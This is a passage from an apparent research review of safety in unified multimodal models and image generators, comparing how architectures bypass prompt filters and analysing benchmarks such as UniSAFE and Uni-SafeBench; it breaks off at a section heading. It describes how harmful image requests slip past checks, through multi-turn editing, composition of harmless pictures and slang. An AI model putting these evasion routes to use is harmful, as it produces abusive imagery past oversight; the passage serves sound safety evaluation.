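Using a language model as the text encoder seems to be the most common choice among open image generators. Qwen-Image-2.0, which appeared in May 2026, still uses a frozen language model, now Qwen3-VL, and accepts prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites six recent systems with such encoders, including the model's own predecessor. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), LongCat-Image uses the same encoder as the first Qwen-Image but splits quoted words into single characters so that the generator spells them correctly.

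The other designs haven't disappeared. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) presents a unified model for images and video that puts all the conditioning in one sequence with the picture, so text and image can affect each other in every layer. In August 2026, *Beyond Text Conditioning* still treated rewritten prompts and learned queries as options worth comparing, but warned that queries to a frozen model may be a narrow bottleneck. These examples are only a rough guide to what people use, because they come from a handful of technical reports rather than a count.

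Much less is known about commercial products. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's hints in 2025 that GPT-4o's image generation feeds the output of a token-by-token model into a diffusion model. OpenAI has not confirmed the details, and the guess may not apply to its later products.

Signal tokens now serve mainly to trigger generation. In JavisGPT, by Liu and colleagues, the backbone emits a special token when a video with sound is needed. The program then inserts learned queries, whose hidden states carry the content that the signal tokens' hidden states carried in NExT-GPT. JavisGPT also keeps NExT-GPT's distance loss and frozen generator. The designs are similar because Wu and Fei, who built NExT-GPT, also worked on JavisGPT.

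For NExT-OMNI, Luo and colleagues trained one network, instead of using separate generators, to predict tokens for text, images, video and audio, with a small output layer for each medium. The network starts from a corrupted sequence and corrects all the tokens in parallel over several steps.

### What each connection allows

The table compares the designs before anyone adds further checks. A monitor that inspects finished pictures would work with any of them.

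| Connection | What reaches the generator | Can a person or text filter read it? | Where a refusal can occur | Original safeguards of the generator that the system skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Words | Yes | In the backbone's reply, or in the image tool's own prompt filter | None |
| Signal tokens (GILL, NExT-GPT) | Vectors made from the emitted tokens' hidden states | No | In the backbone's reply, if it emits no signal token | Any filter on the generator's prompt, and any safety training of its text encoder |
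| Learned queries (MetaQuery, BLIP3-o) | Vectors made from the inserted queries' hidden states | No | Only in a step before the program inserts the queries | In MetaQuery, any prompt filter and any safety training of the text encoder; fine-tuning may also weaken the generator's own |
| Language model as text encoder (Qwen-Image) | Hidden states of the request | Not the vectors, but the request itself is readable | Only in a separate check before encoding | None, because the generator never had another encoder |
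| One sequence of text and image tokens (Janus Pro) | Nothing, because one network does both jobs | The text is readable, and the image tokens become so after decoding | Before the first image token, if the program lets the model answer in words | None, because there is no earlier generator |
| Text prediction with diffusion (Bagel) | Internal states that text and picture share in each layer | The text is readable, but the internal states are not | Before denoising begins, if the program lets the model answer in words | None, because there is no earlier generator |

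An entry of "none" in the last column means that a system skips no existing safeguards, which doesn't make it safe. Janus Pro has none to skip because it wasn't built on an existing generator that might have had some.

A text filter can always read what the user typed, but unreadable vectors may depend on much more than the latest message. Suppose a user tells a violent story over ten messages, uploads a photograph, and then types "Now draw the ending." A filter would find nothing unsafe in that last message. With a written prompt, the backbone has to describe the ending in words, which the filter can check, but with signal tokens or learned queries the description exists only as vectors.

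### Why a refusal in text may not reach the picture

A chatbot that won't describe an atrocity might still help to draw one. Developers teach refusal by training the model so that, after a harmful request, the words of a refusal become more probable than the words of a helpful answer. The argument is that this training doesn't apply in a system that never uses the backbone to predict the next word.

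The vectors may still contain a trace of the refusal. If a language model is about to refuse, the hidden state at the end of the prompt must already differ from the one that precedes a helpful answer. Qwen-Image's template stops at exactly this point, so its vectors could include that difference. A generator would use the difference only if doing so had helped it during training.

That training consists of captions paired with pictures. For BLIP3-o, Chen and colleagues put each caption into a sentence that asked the model to generate an image from it. The larger version learned from about 55 million images, and the right response to every caption was a picture. A second round, with about 60,000 examples, addressed weaknesses such as complex gestures, common objects, landmarks and written words. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a further stage in which reward models score its pictures on aesthetics, match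 with the text, portrait quality, instruction following and visual consistency. A picture that faithfully followed a harmful instruction would probably score higher on several of these than a milder one.

Developers can limit the harm by filtering the training images. In the first stage of Qwen-Image's training, the Qwen team removed images with sexual, violent or otherwise offensive content. A generator trained on few gory images should be worse at producing them. But filtering doesn't teach the generator to refuse, and its effect depends on how much the filter missed. It also does little to prevent images that are harmful because of how they are used, such as forged documents, since these look like ordinary training images.

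Some systems, including Qwen-Image and the basic learned-query design, call the generator no matter how the backbone would have replied. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the language model in Qwen-Image, BLIP3-o and JavisGPT. When used as a chatbot, it may refuse a violent request. In Qwen-Image, the same weights process the same request, but the program uses their hidden states without having the model write a reply.

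The step fails for written prompts and signal tokens, because the generator can't start until the backbone produces them. In JavisGPT, the backbone could decline in words and leave out the special token. Whether Janus Pro and Bagel can refuse depends on the program around the model. If the program puts the model into drawing mode as soon as a request arrives, the model can't answer in words. A model that chooses the mode itself can refuse, although training that paired every image request with a picture would have discouraged refusal.

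So a refusal in text need not carry over to images. Peng and colleagues reach a similar view of open unified models, whose image pipeline they consider "structurally difficult" to combine with refusal. The open models they tested never explicitly refused a request for an image. An experiment by Pan and colleagues also fits this argument. They connected the same generator to Qwen2.5-3B, which has no training as an assistant, and then to the version that has it. Both scored 0.79 on GenEval, and their DPG-Bench scores were 81.3 and 81.1. Assistant training therefore hardly affected how well the pictures matched ordinary prompts, which is what these tests measure. The tests could easily miss a difference in how the two versions handle harmful prompts.

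We can predict a weakness from a system's design, but we can't measure it that way. A system with the weakness might still produce few harmful pictures if its training data were clean or it had a good output monitor, and one without it might produce many if its backbone rarely refused anything.

### Reasoning before drawing, and classifying vectors

Developers can restore the missing step by having the backbone reason about the request in words before the generator produces an image. The backbone may then detect that two harmless-looking parts add up to a harmful picture, and decline or plan a milder scene. OpenAI's thinking mode, for instance, adds this kind of reasoning. This seems to me the strongest reply to the argument, because the backbone learned to refuse in text and can apply that training when it reasons in text.

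The backbone's reasoning helps little if the program still draws the image after the backbone concludes that it should refuse.

A model can rewrite a prompt without considering whether to fulfil it. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a prompt enhancer, which refines the input when the generator can draw something but misunderstands the instruction. An enhancer with a policy to follow could soften or reject a harmful request, but one that aims only for accuracy would help the generator carry it out.

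A classifier can also learn which vectors lead to harmful pictures, even if no person can interpret the vectors. GILL already uses a classifier on the hidden states of image tokens to choose between retrieving a picture and generating one. That classifier did poorly, but the choice is largely a matter of taste, and explicit sexual content or gore may well be easier to detect. However, each system has its own vectors, so developers would probably have to train a new classifier whenever they changed the backbone or the connector.

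Commercial services appear to put much of their protection outside the model that talks to the user. Lee and colleagues distinguished refusals that a model writes itself from blocks by the surrounding system, which returns an error or nothing. When the task called for text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself. When it called for an image, every refusal they recorded from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 was a system block, which they think may come from additional filters around image generation. An outside tester can't tell what triggered such a block, so a hidden language model that checks requests could also be responsible.

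## Experiments that give the same prompts to diffusion models and unified models

Leng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, giving the same prompts to two Stable Diffusion models and five unified models. The unified models produced more unsafe images. Much of the difference seems to arise because the diffusion models often failed to draw anything recognisable.

### The models and the prompts

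The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version, which can generate an image in as few as four denoising steps. The unified models were Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. Leng and colleagues mention in their supplement that TokenFlow and VILA-U can't produce text while in image-generation mode, so those two couldn't refuse in words.

The 1,184 prompts came from five sets.

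| Set | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lexica | 404 | Keyword searches for unsafe content in a gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures |
| 4chan | 500 | Toxic posts from an anonymous message board, chosen because they have the grammar of photo captions |
| I2P | 220 | Prompts with pictures already flagged as unsafe |
| Template | 30 | Unsafe phrases inserted into one fixed list of tags |
| TemplateLong | 30 | The Template prompts, rewritten by hand as long descriptive sentences |

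People wrote the Lexica prompts for Stable Diffusion, and the I2P prompts had already led to unsafe pictures. If anything, choosing these prompts should have raised the diffusion models' scores.

Each model generated ten images for every prompt, 82,880 in all, with external filters switched off. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier, then labelled each image safe or unsafe. A model's unsafe score for a prompt is the share of its ten images labelled unsafe. The classifier's labels matched the consensus of two human annotators for 89.2% of a sample of 400 images.

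### Higher scores for most of the unified models

On the long descriptive prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 0.280 and Turbo 0.200, while the unified models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. This set has only 30 prompts, and the rewriting added harmful detail as well as length, so we can't attribute the scores to length alone.

Leng and colleagues report a difference in the same direction on the other four sets. They repeated the scoring with a second classifier, Unsafe Diffusion, which had agreed with the annotators 73.5% of the time. They also used it to score output from another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell.

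| Model | Lexica | 4chan | I2P | TemplateLong | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.187 | 0.012 | 0.107 | 0.383 | 0.410 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.216 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.337 | 0.430 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.350 | 0.490 |
| Janus Pro | 0.314 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.657 | 0.700 |
| Bagel | 0.302 | 0.106 | 0.217 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| VILA-U | 0.345 | 0.387 | 0.202 | 0.443 | 0.607 |
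| TokenFlow | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| Janus | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.313 | 0.390 |

These scores support a narrower claim than the one Leng and colleagues take them to confirm. Bagel, Janus Pro and VILA-U score above all three diffusion models, apart from a near tie between Bagel and FLUX.1-schnell on the 4chan set. But Janus and TokenFlow score below every diffusion model on the Template prompts, and Janus is again the lowest of all on the long prompts. These reversals may be partly noise, because the second classifier is the less accurate of the two. Still, the scores suggest that unified models differ from each other about as much as they differ from diffusion models.

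Leng and colleagues also tested DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI diffusion model, which scored close to zero on most sets. They attribute this largely to the filters in OpenAI's service, so we can infer little about the model itself from these scores. When they added an external image filter to the original seven models, the unified models still scored higher in nearly every case.

The diffusion and unified models differed most clearly when the prompts were in Chinese. Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts, and bilingual experts corrected the translations. Both Stable Diffusion models scored zero on every prompt, because their images were damaged or unrelated to the request. The unified models, Janus and VILA-U, averaged 0.183 and 0.243. Their comprehension was probably worse in Chinese than in English too. VILA-U had scored 0.460 on the English versions even with the external filter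 removing some of its unsafe images, nearly twice its unfiltered score in Chinese.

Slang had a similar effect in a single example, a prompt that used a vulgar figure of speech for a filthy, run-down place. The Stable Diffusion models drew the words literally, while Janus and VILA-U drew decaying surroundings. A keyword filter would probably have caught the swearing in this prompt, but a user could describe something harmful with a figure of speech that contains no suspicious words.

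### Damaged pictures that count as safe

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often responded to complicated prompts with black patches, meaningless shapes or illegible lettering. Sometimes the image showed only the words of the prompt. The classifier usually labelled such images safe, which lowered the diffusion models' scores.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 50 prompts from the 4chan set, chosen for varied and complex language. They also wrote a harmless version of each prompt, replacing the unsafe words and keeping the rest of the sentence, to check whether a safety mechanism inside the diffusion models was deliberately garbling images when prompts contained unsafe words. Every model generated ten images for each version, and people marked the damaged ones.

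| Model | Damaged, harmless prompts | Damaged, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |
| Janus Pro | 0% | 0% |

The rates barely depend on whether the prompt is harmful, so a hidden safety mechanism is an unlikely cause. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Leng and colleagues conclude that the unified models look less safe because they understand complex language better, not because their safety training is poorer.

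The experiment clearly shows that the damage happens and lowers the scores, but it is less conclusive about the cause. Weak comprehension could explain it, but a model might also understand a message-board post and still draw it as lettering because such posts often appear as text in its training images.

### Correcting the scores

Suppose a diffusion model draws 100 images from unsafe prompts, and the classifier labels 10 of them unsafe. The measured score is 0.10. If 80 of the images are damaged and all of those count as safe, then the 10 unsafe images are among the 20 intact ones, and the score among intact images is 0.50. In general, if $m$ is the measured score and $d$ the share of damaged images, the score among intact images is

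$$s = \frac{m}{1-d}$$

The correction assumes that the classifier never labels a damaged image unsafe. Using the 99.4% figure instead of 100% lowers the result in the example only from 0.50 to about 0.48. Treating $s$ as the score the model would have had without any damage also requires assuming that the prompts it drew successfully were as likely to give unsafe pictures as the ones it garbled. This second assumption is harder to defend, because simple, blunt requests may be both easier to draw and more explicit, in which case the correction gives too high a score.

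The 80% figure can't apply to the long descriptive prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.280 on them, so at least 28% of its images must have been intact enough for the classifier to call them unsafe, and the damage rate was roughly 72% at most. Without a measured rate, we can only calculate how much damage would explain the gap. If the unified models' images were all intact, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would match TokenFlow with a damage rate of 7% and Janus Pro with 54%. For Turbo, the rates would be 33% and 67%. Damage could therefore easily explain the lead of TokenFlow, the lowest-scoring unified model, but it would have to be very common to explain the lead of Janus Pro, the highest-scoring one.

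We can use the measured damage rates to correct the second classifier's scores on the 4chan set, although the 50 sampled prompts were probably harder than the rest. The correction raises Turbo's score from 0.076 to about 0.22, above every unified model except VILA-U. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rises only from 0.012 to 0.06 and still has the lowest score. The correction is large, but it raises the two diffusion models' scores by different amounts and leaves VILA-U's score clearly the highest.

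The uncorrected scores are the right ones for estimating how many harmful images people would get from these prompts, because a garbled picture harms nobody. By that measure, most of the unified models produced more harmful images than the diffusion models. The scores are a poor guide to whether a model has learned to avoid harm, because a model that also spoils three quarters of the harmless requests in the same style is failing at its task. The protection its failures provide is accidental and should disappear as diffusion models improve.

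### Two further tests

Leng and colleagues suspected that unified models might also make pictures worse by adding toxic detail as they interpret a prompt, but rejected the idea after asking three of these models to rephrase the long prompts in text. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the original prompts averaged 0.368, while the rephrased versions averaged 0.247 for Bagel, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus Pro.

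Janus Pro toned down the wording most, yet its images from the same prompts had the highest unsafe score. Any restraint the models have in text evidently didn't carry over to their images, which is consistent with the argument based on their design. But the test can't rule out that the models embellish prompts while drawing, since they don't write a new prompt at that stage. Also, a toxicity score measures offensive wording, and a politely worded prompt can still describe a gruesome scene.

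The other test used the gender-neutral sexual prompts, for which some unified models depicted one gender far more often than the other. Two annotators judged whether the people in each picture appeared male or female, and agreed 95.6% of the time. Leng and colleagues didn't give these prompts to the diffusion models, so the test doesn't show whether those models would have been more balanced.

### Systems the comparison leaves out

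None of the five unified models uses signal tokens, so the scores don't directly apply to GILL or NExT-GPT. The experiments also don't include a system like Qwen-Image, which uses a frozen language model as its text encoder. All five unified models are fairly small open models, and a commercial product with a larger backbone and more safety training could behave quite differently. The main comparison has only two diffusion models, one of which is a faster version of the other, so a quirk of Stable Diffusion 3.5 could look like a property of diffusion models in general. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, make a similar complaint about studies of attacks on image generators, which typically test a few standard models.

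Some evidence suggests such a quirk, or at least an unlucky match between model and prompts. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared five diffusion models and found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the highest rate of hateful content, at 70.0%, ahead of FLUX.1-dev at 62.0%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 could hardly have reached that rate if it had garbled most of its images.

### Clearly worded prompts

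If poor comprehension protects diffusion models, the protection should shrink when the prompts are easy to understand. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* provides a rough test. The researchers collected 12,251 risky prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the intended content clear. Removing near-duplicates and ineffective prompts left 6,432, in 14 categories that include sexual content, violence, illegal activity, copyrighted characters and political figures.

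The rewriting made the prompts much more fluent. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and it is lower for more fluent text. The finished prompts had a perplexity of 86, compared with 2,511 for the collection that supplied Leng and colleagues' Lexica and Template prompts and 2,587 for I2P.

Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt with eight open models. They counted a prompt as successful if a detector found the intended risky content in at least one of the two images. The detector, a small multimodal model given a description of what to look for, was right about 91.8% of the time.

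| Model | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% |
| HiDream | 90.3% |
| FLUX | 88.9% |
| Janus Pro | 88.8% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% |
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% |

Janus Pro, the only unified model here, scored in the middle of the newer diffusion models. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, it scored more than twice as high as either diffusion model on the long prompts. This difference fits the explanation that clear wording removes most of the diffusion models' accidental protection.

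Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. This complicates the comparison because it tends to raise those two models' scores. HiDream and CogView4 weren't used to select prompts, and one scored higher than Janus Pro and the other lower. Because the experiment tested only one unified model, it can't show that unified models in general are no riskier than diffusion models. The percentages also aren't comparable with Leng and colleagues' scores. A model that produced unsafe content in half of its images would score 0.50 by Leng and colleagues' measure but about 75% here, because each prompt gets two images and counts as unsafe if either one is.

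Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are riskier because they follow instructions better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded with 73.7% of the prompts for logos and Stable Diffusion 3 with 98.2%, presumably because logos often require legible lettering. But a capable model can still be bad at producing one kind of harmful image. PixArt-alpha succeeded with only 20.8% of explicit sexual prompts, compared with 97.6% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues infer from the way PixArt-alpha's pictures departed from the prompts that its developers deliberately suppressed sexual content.

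### Attempts to separate comprehension from safety

A fair comparison would use systems that follow ordinary prompts equally well. Peng and colleagues partly address this by reporting each unified model's unsafe rate alongside its score for following complicated harmless prompts. JanusFlow had both the lowest score, 0.318, and the lowest unsafe rate, 15.1%. Show-o2 and Bagel had the highest scores, 0.392 and 0.375, and unsafe rates of 20.8% and 22.1%. Emu3, Harmon, Tar-1.5B and Janus Pro fell between JanusFlow and these two on both measures. None of the models ever explicitly refused to draw, so differences in how well they follow prompts may explain much of the variation in unsafe rates. However, the comparison covers only seven models, none of them diffusion models.

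Newer systems show a similar pattern. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which covers harm beyond overtly harmful imagery, separately measures refusal, how well the picture matches the prompt, and harm. This makes it much harder to mistake a failed picture for a safe one. The eleven image generators refused only 2.45% of requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, but it also matched the prompts most closely, and 94.62% of its assessed images scored above 4 on the main measure of harm. Google's Gemini Nano Banana followed the prompts less closely, and 24.81% of its assessed images scored above 4.

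Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, came closest to holding comprehension constant. They trained the same generator several times with the same frozen text encoder, changing only the training images, and gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 designed to elicit harm. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% when no training images were labelled unsafe to 26.4% when 9.6% of them were. Filtering the data had no measurable effect on image quality or on how well the pictures matched their captions, so comprehension can't explain the difference.

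The seven models Leng and colleagues tested were also trained on different data, and this experiment suggests that such differences alone could shift the results by about ten percentage points. That is more than the gap between TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the long prompts, but much less than the gap between Janus Pro and either diffusion model. The two experiments used different prompts and classifiers, so the ten-point figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

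Friedrich and colleagues also kept the clean training data but replaced the text encoder, T5-Gemma, with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP with safety training. The unsafe share fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. So the model that interprets the prompt can make a generator safer even when it cannot refuse. Some of the reduction may be due to weaker comprehension, since T5-Gemma is a different and larger language model. Comparing SafeCLIP with ordinary CLIP would better isolate the effect of safety training.

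None of these studies compares the same generator with and without a backbone on harmful prompts after checking how well each version follows harmless ones. GILL and plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 would suit this test because they share a generator, and Koh and colleagues have already measured how closely each follows a harmless story.

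## Experiments that ask for the same harm as text and as an image

A unified model can respond to a harmful request with text or an image. If it was trained to refuse only in text, as the argument from design suggests, it should produce harmful output more often as images. In 2026 tests, Lee and colleagues found higher unsafe rates for images than for text in nearly every model, but Peng and colleagues found the opposite for several open models. The results seem to differ mostly because the two teams worded their requests differently and used different models to judge the images.

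### One target, several tasks

Lee and colleagues published UniSAFE, a test set of 6,802 cases, in March 2026. Each case starts from a trigger, the smallest element that makes a request break the policy, such as "knife attack". The researchers chose 20 triggers for each subcategory of harm and had Gemini 2.5 Pro place each one in a plausible setting, such as a kitchen with two chefs. Each resulting description, called a target, describes what a malicious user might want. Gemini then turned the targets into different tasks, and at least two people checked each case.

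| Task | What the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | The description of the target | Image |
| Image editing | A harmless picture and an instruction that is harmless on its own | Image |
| Image composition | Two harmless pictures and an instruction to combine them | Image |
| Multi-turn editing | Four requests in a row, the first for a harmless picture | Image |
| Text-to-text | An instruction that leads to harmful text | Text |
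| Image-to-text | An instruction of the same kind, as writing on a white background | Text |
| Multimodal understanding | A picture and a question that each supply part of the request | Text |

The four image tasks share one set of 781 targets, and the three text tasks share a separate set of 1,226. Comparing two image tasks, such as text-to-image and composition, therefore keeps the intended harm fixed, but comparing text tasks with image tasks does not. Only the text targets include malware, private data and scams, and only the image targets include misuse of trademarks or a person's likeness.

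Even a category that appears in both sets can mean different things in each. A text about an illegal act can explain how to commit it, while a picture may only show it. Peng and colleagues found that Bagel gave safe answers to only 6.7% of written questions about illegal activities, compared with 63.3% of image requests in that category. For self-harm, text was safer, with 57.1% safe answers compared with 20.0% for images. Each figure is based on 60 requests or fewer, but together they show that a different mix of categories could widen, close or reverse a gap between text and images.

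### GPT-5, Gemini and the three judges

Three AI models judged every output in UniSAFE: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each decided whether the output broke the rules and gave it a risk rating of 0 (refusal), 1 (harmless), 2 (moderate risk) or 3 (high risk). The attack success rates below are averages of the three judges' verdicts.

| Model | Text-to-text | Text-to-image | Editing | Composition | Multi-turn |
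|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 60.6% | – | – | – |
| OmniGen2 | 44.3% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Nexus-Gen | 43.1% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 produced unsafe output about four times as often when the request was for an image. The risk ratings help to explain this, because only a refusal scores 0. If $u$ is the share of unsafe outputs and $a$ the average rating, the share of refusals $r$ must satisfy

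$$1 + u - a \le r \le 1 + 2u - a$$

GPT-5's average rating was 0.47 for text-to-text, 0.78 for text-to-image and 1.27 for composition. It therefore refused roughly 59% to 65% of the text requests, 48% to 75% of the text-to-image requests and 8% to 43% of the compositions. The lower limit of each range applies if every unsafe output was a moderate risk, and the upper limit if every one was a high risk. So GPT-5 refused clearly less often when the harm was split between two pictures than when the request described it in words.

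Gemini's gap between text and images is smaller and less certain. The Gemini row combines text from Gemini 2.5 Pro with images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the direction of the gap depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 22.6% of the text and 45.4% of the text-to-image outputs unsafe, whereas GPT-5 nano rated 52.3% and 48.9% unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was judging its own text, but it was also more lenient than GPT-5 nano on other models' text, so its lower figure may not reflect bias towards its own output. Human annotators, who rated a sample, gave Gemini's text an average risk of 1.69 and its text-to-image outputs 1.42. For GPT-5, the annotators and both judges rated the images as riskier than the text.

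The correlation of 0.962 between the AI judges and the annotators is based on 20 pairs of averages, each for one model on one task. It shows that the judges and annotators rank these combinations in much the same order. It is weaker evidence that they agree on a particular picture or on the size of the gap between two tasks.

### Show-o and the other open models

Show-o has the widest gap, 15.5% for text against 60.6% for images, but its low text score probably reflects limited ability rather than caution. Its language model is the small Phi-1.5, and Show-o scored only 0.274 on MMMU, a mostly multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. On image-to-text, its attack success rate was 0.0% and its average rating was exactly 1.00, so every answer was harmless and none was a refusal, most likely because Show-o couldn't read the instruction in the picture.

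Its successor, Show-o2, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both rates rose, to 54.1% for text-to-text and 65.8% for text-to-image. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 12 because the text-to-text rate rose much more. Lee and colleagues suspect that Qwen is a risky starting point, but the rates may also have risen because a model that understands more requests can carry out more of them.

Seven of the other open models do about 10 to 17 points worse on text-to-image than on text-to-text, while Nexus-Gen shows no such gap. Averaged across all the tasks they support, Nexus-Gen, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1 are slightly to clearly worse on text, because their rates of unsafe output are low for composition and multi-turn editing. The claim that images are "consistently more vulnerable" is therefore true of direct requests, with one near tie, but not of every image task.

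The paper gives the number of models as both 14 and 15. Its results have 15 rows, but Qwen-Image generates only images and Qwen2.5-VL only text, so the count of 14 probably treats them as one system. The next table sorts the open models that can generate images by how the language model connects to the image generation.

| Connection | Attack success rate, text-to-image |
|---|---|
| A language model's hidden states condition a separate generator | Qwen-Image 73.1%, UniWorld-V1 59.6%, OmniGen2 55.8% |
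| Learned queries or a fixed set of output vectors | UniPic2.0 65.3%, BLIP3-o 61.6%, UniLiP 60.5%, SEED-X 57.8% |
| The backbone predicts image embeddings, which a diffusion decoder turns into pixels | Nexus-Gen 42.6% |
| One sequence of text and image tokens | Janus Pro 64.1% |
| Text prediction and diffusion in one network | Bagel 66.8%, Show-o2 65.8%, Show-o 60.6% |

A few models fit their row only loosely. UniWorld-V1 keeps its generator's own text encoder alongside the language model, and UniLiP passes on hidden states as well as queries.

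The type of connection doesn't predict the unsafe rate well. The rates of the three models in the first row differ more from each other than most of the rows do. Only Nexus-Gen stands out, and the judges disagreed about it, perhaps because many of its pictures were unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 26.5% of Nexus-Gen's text-to-image outputs unsafe, while GPT-5 nano rated 63.5% unsafe.

These models also differ in their language models, generators and training images, and in how well they follow a prompt, so the table can't isolate the effect of the connection. Lee and colleagues argue that better models are less safe, and report a correlation of 0.528 between image attack success and scores on the prompt-matching test GenEval. But the image attack scores they list for their four models give a correlation of about −0.28. The two differ because the listed scores average all the image tasks a model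 supports, while the reported correlation closely matches the one for text-to-image alone. With only four models, neither correlation is reliable. The link between capability and unsafe output looks stronger for text, but it also rests on four models, and Show-o accounts for much of it.

### How harmless parts combine

Combining a portrait of a politician with a photograph of a crime scene can produce an image that falsely accuses the politician. Both inputs are ordinary news pictures and the harm comes only from combining them, so a filter that inspects each input separately would find nothing to block. To catch the harm, a system must work out what the combined image would show before generating it, or inspect the result.

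Inspecting the result works better for some harms than for others. A monitor can detect a wound without information about the picture's origin. But a convincing fake picture of an arrest looks like a photograph of a real one, so the monitor also needs the user's request and any material they supplied.

Multi-turn editing spreads a harmful request across several messages. The first asks for a harmless picture, the next ones add context, and by the fourth, a small change described in innocent terms is enough to complete the harmful scene. A check of only the latest message would miss this.

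These comparisons are the best controlled in UniSAFE because the image tasks share their targets. GPT-5's rate rose from 26.4% for a direct request to 34.8% for composition. Gemini's barely changed for composition but rose by about 10 points for multi-turn editing. The open models' rates fell instead. The three that support composition averaged 27.6% on it, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial systems, even though open models are usually less safe on direct requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instruction and drew something arbitrary. Fewer of their pictures in these tasks received the highest risk rating, which fits that explanation.

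The way the team made the input pictures may also have affected the results. The team generated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and discarded any case the model refused. The remaining inputs had therefore already passed that model's checks, which probably made the test harder for Gemini's safeguards in particular.

Peng and colleagues also tested combinations of harmless parts, but the models answered in text. In one case, a parent asked which student in a photograph would make the best maths tutor, and a model chose a boy in a blue suit because he looked confident. Gemini refused 64.5% of requests in which the written question was openly harmful, but only 13.1% of requests in which the picture and the question each looked harmless. Its rate of unsafe answers was 2.2% for the first kind of request and 8.0% for the second. Some of these combinations are mild enough that a careful answer is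 better than a refusal, so the rise in unsafe answers is more informative than the fall in refusals.

### Whether models recognise their own unsafe output

A model might produce a harmful image because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because recognising it has no effect on what it generates. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking each model whether its own output was unsafe and comparing its answers with an external judge's verdicts. Their self-awareness score is the share of outputs on which the model's answer matched the judge's. Most models scored around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest average risk but also a low self-awareness score, which the team interprets as a trade-off between producing safe output and recognising unsafe output.

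The score doesn't support that reading very well. Suppose a model produces ten pictures and the external judge finds six of them unsafe. If the model calls all ten unsafe, it agrees with the judge on six and scores 60%. A model that correctly labels three of the unsafe pictures and three of the safe ones also scores 60%, but it misses half of the unsafe ones. A model with few unsafe outputs, such as GPT-5, can get a low score by labeling too many of its harmless ones unsafe.

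The paper also reports cases in which models recognised a harmful request and fulfilled it anyway. These cases are more relevant to how backbones affect safety, because they suggest that the backbone detected the harm but the program did not use that information. A better measure would be the share of a model's unsafe pictures that the same model classifies as unsafe, along with the share of safe pictures it wrongly flags.

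### Intrinsic and contextual safety

Peng and colleagues' test set, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 malicious requests in seven tasks. The requests in three tasks are for harmful text, a harmful image or a harmful edit, and the other four tasks consist of questions about a picture. The team tested 16 models: two language models, three that accept pictures but produce only text, nine open unified models, and the closed systems GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

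The team checks each output on its own, which it calls intrinsic safety, and together with the intent of the request, which it calls contextual safety. For the contextual check, an AI model first writes a short summary of the harmful intent, and the judge receives this summary along with the output. An output counts as safe overall only if it passes both checks.

One check is not enough for Show-o2's images, because each check misses some that the other flags as unsafe. Of the images, 20.8% failed the contextual check, 25.9% failed the intrinsic check, and 34.1% failed at least one. So 12.6% failed both, 8.2% failed only the contextual check, and 13.3% failed only the intrinsic check.

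Peng and colleagues give a different reason for using both checks, based on how often each disagreed with people. The contextual judge was wrong in 163 cases and the intrinsic judge in 185, with only 55 cases in common. This shows that the judges make different mistakes, but they could do so even if both were checking for the same harm.

Edited pictures are the hardest to judge without context. The intrinsic judge agreed with people on 79.9% of edits, and the contextual judge agreed with them on 93.0%. If a user asks a model to make someone look injured, the result may be a faint mark that means little to anyone who hasn't seen the request.

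### Text against images in Uni-SafeBench

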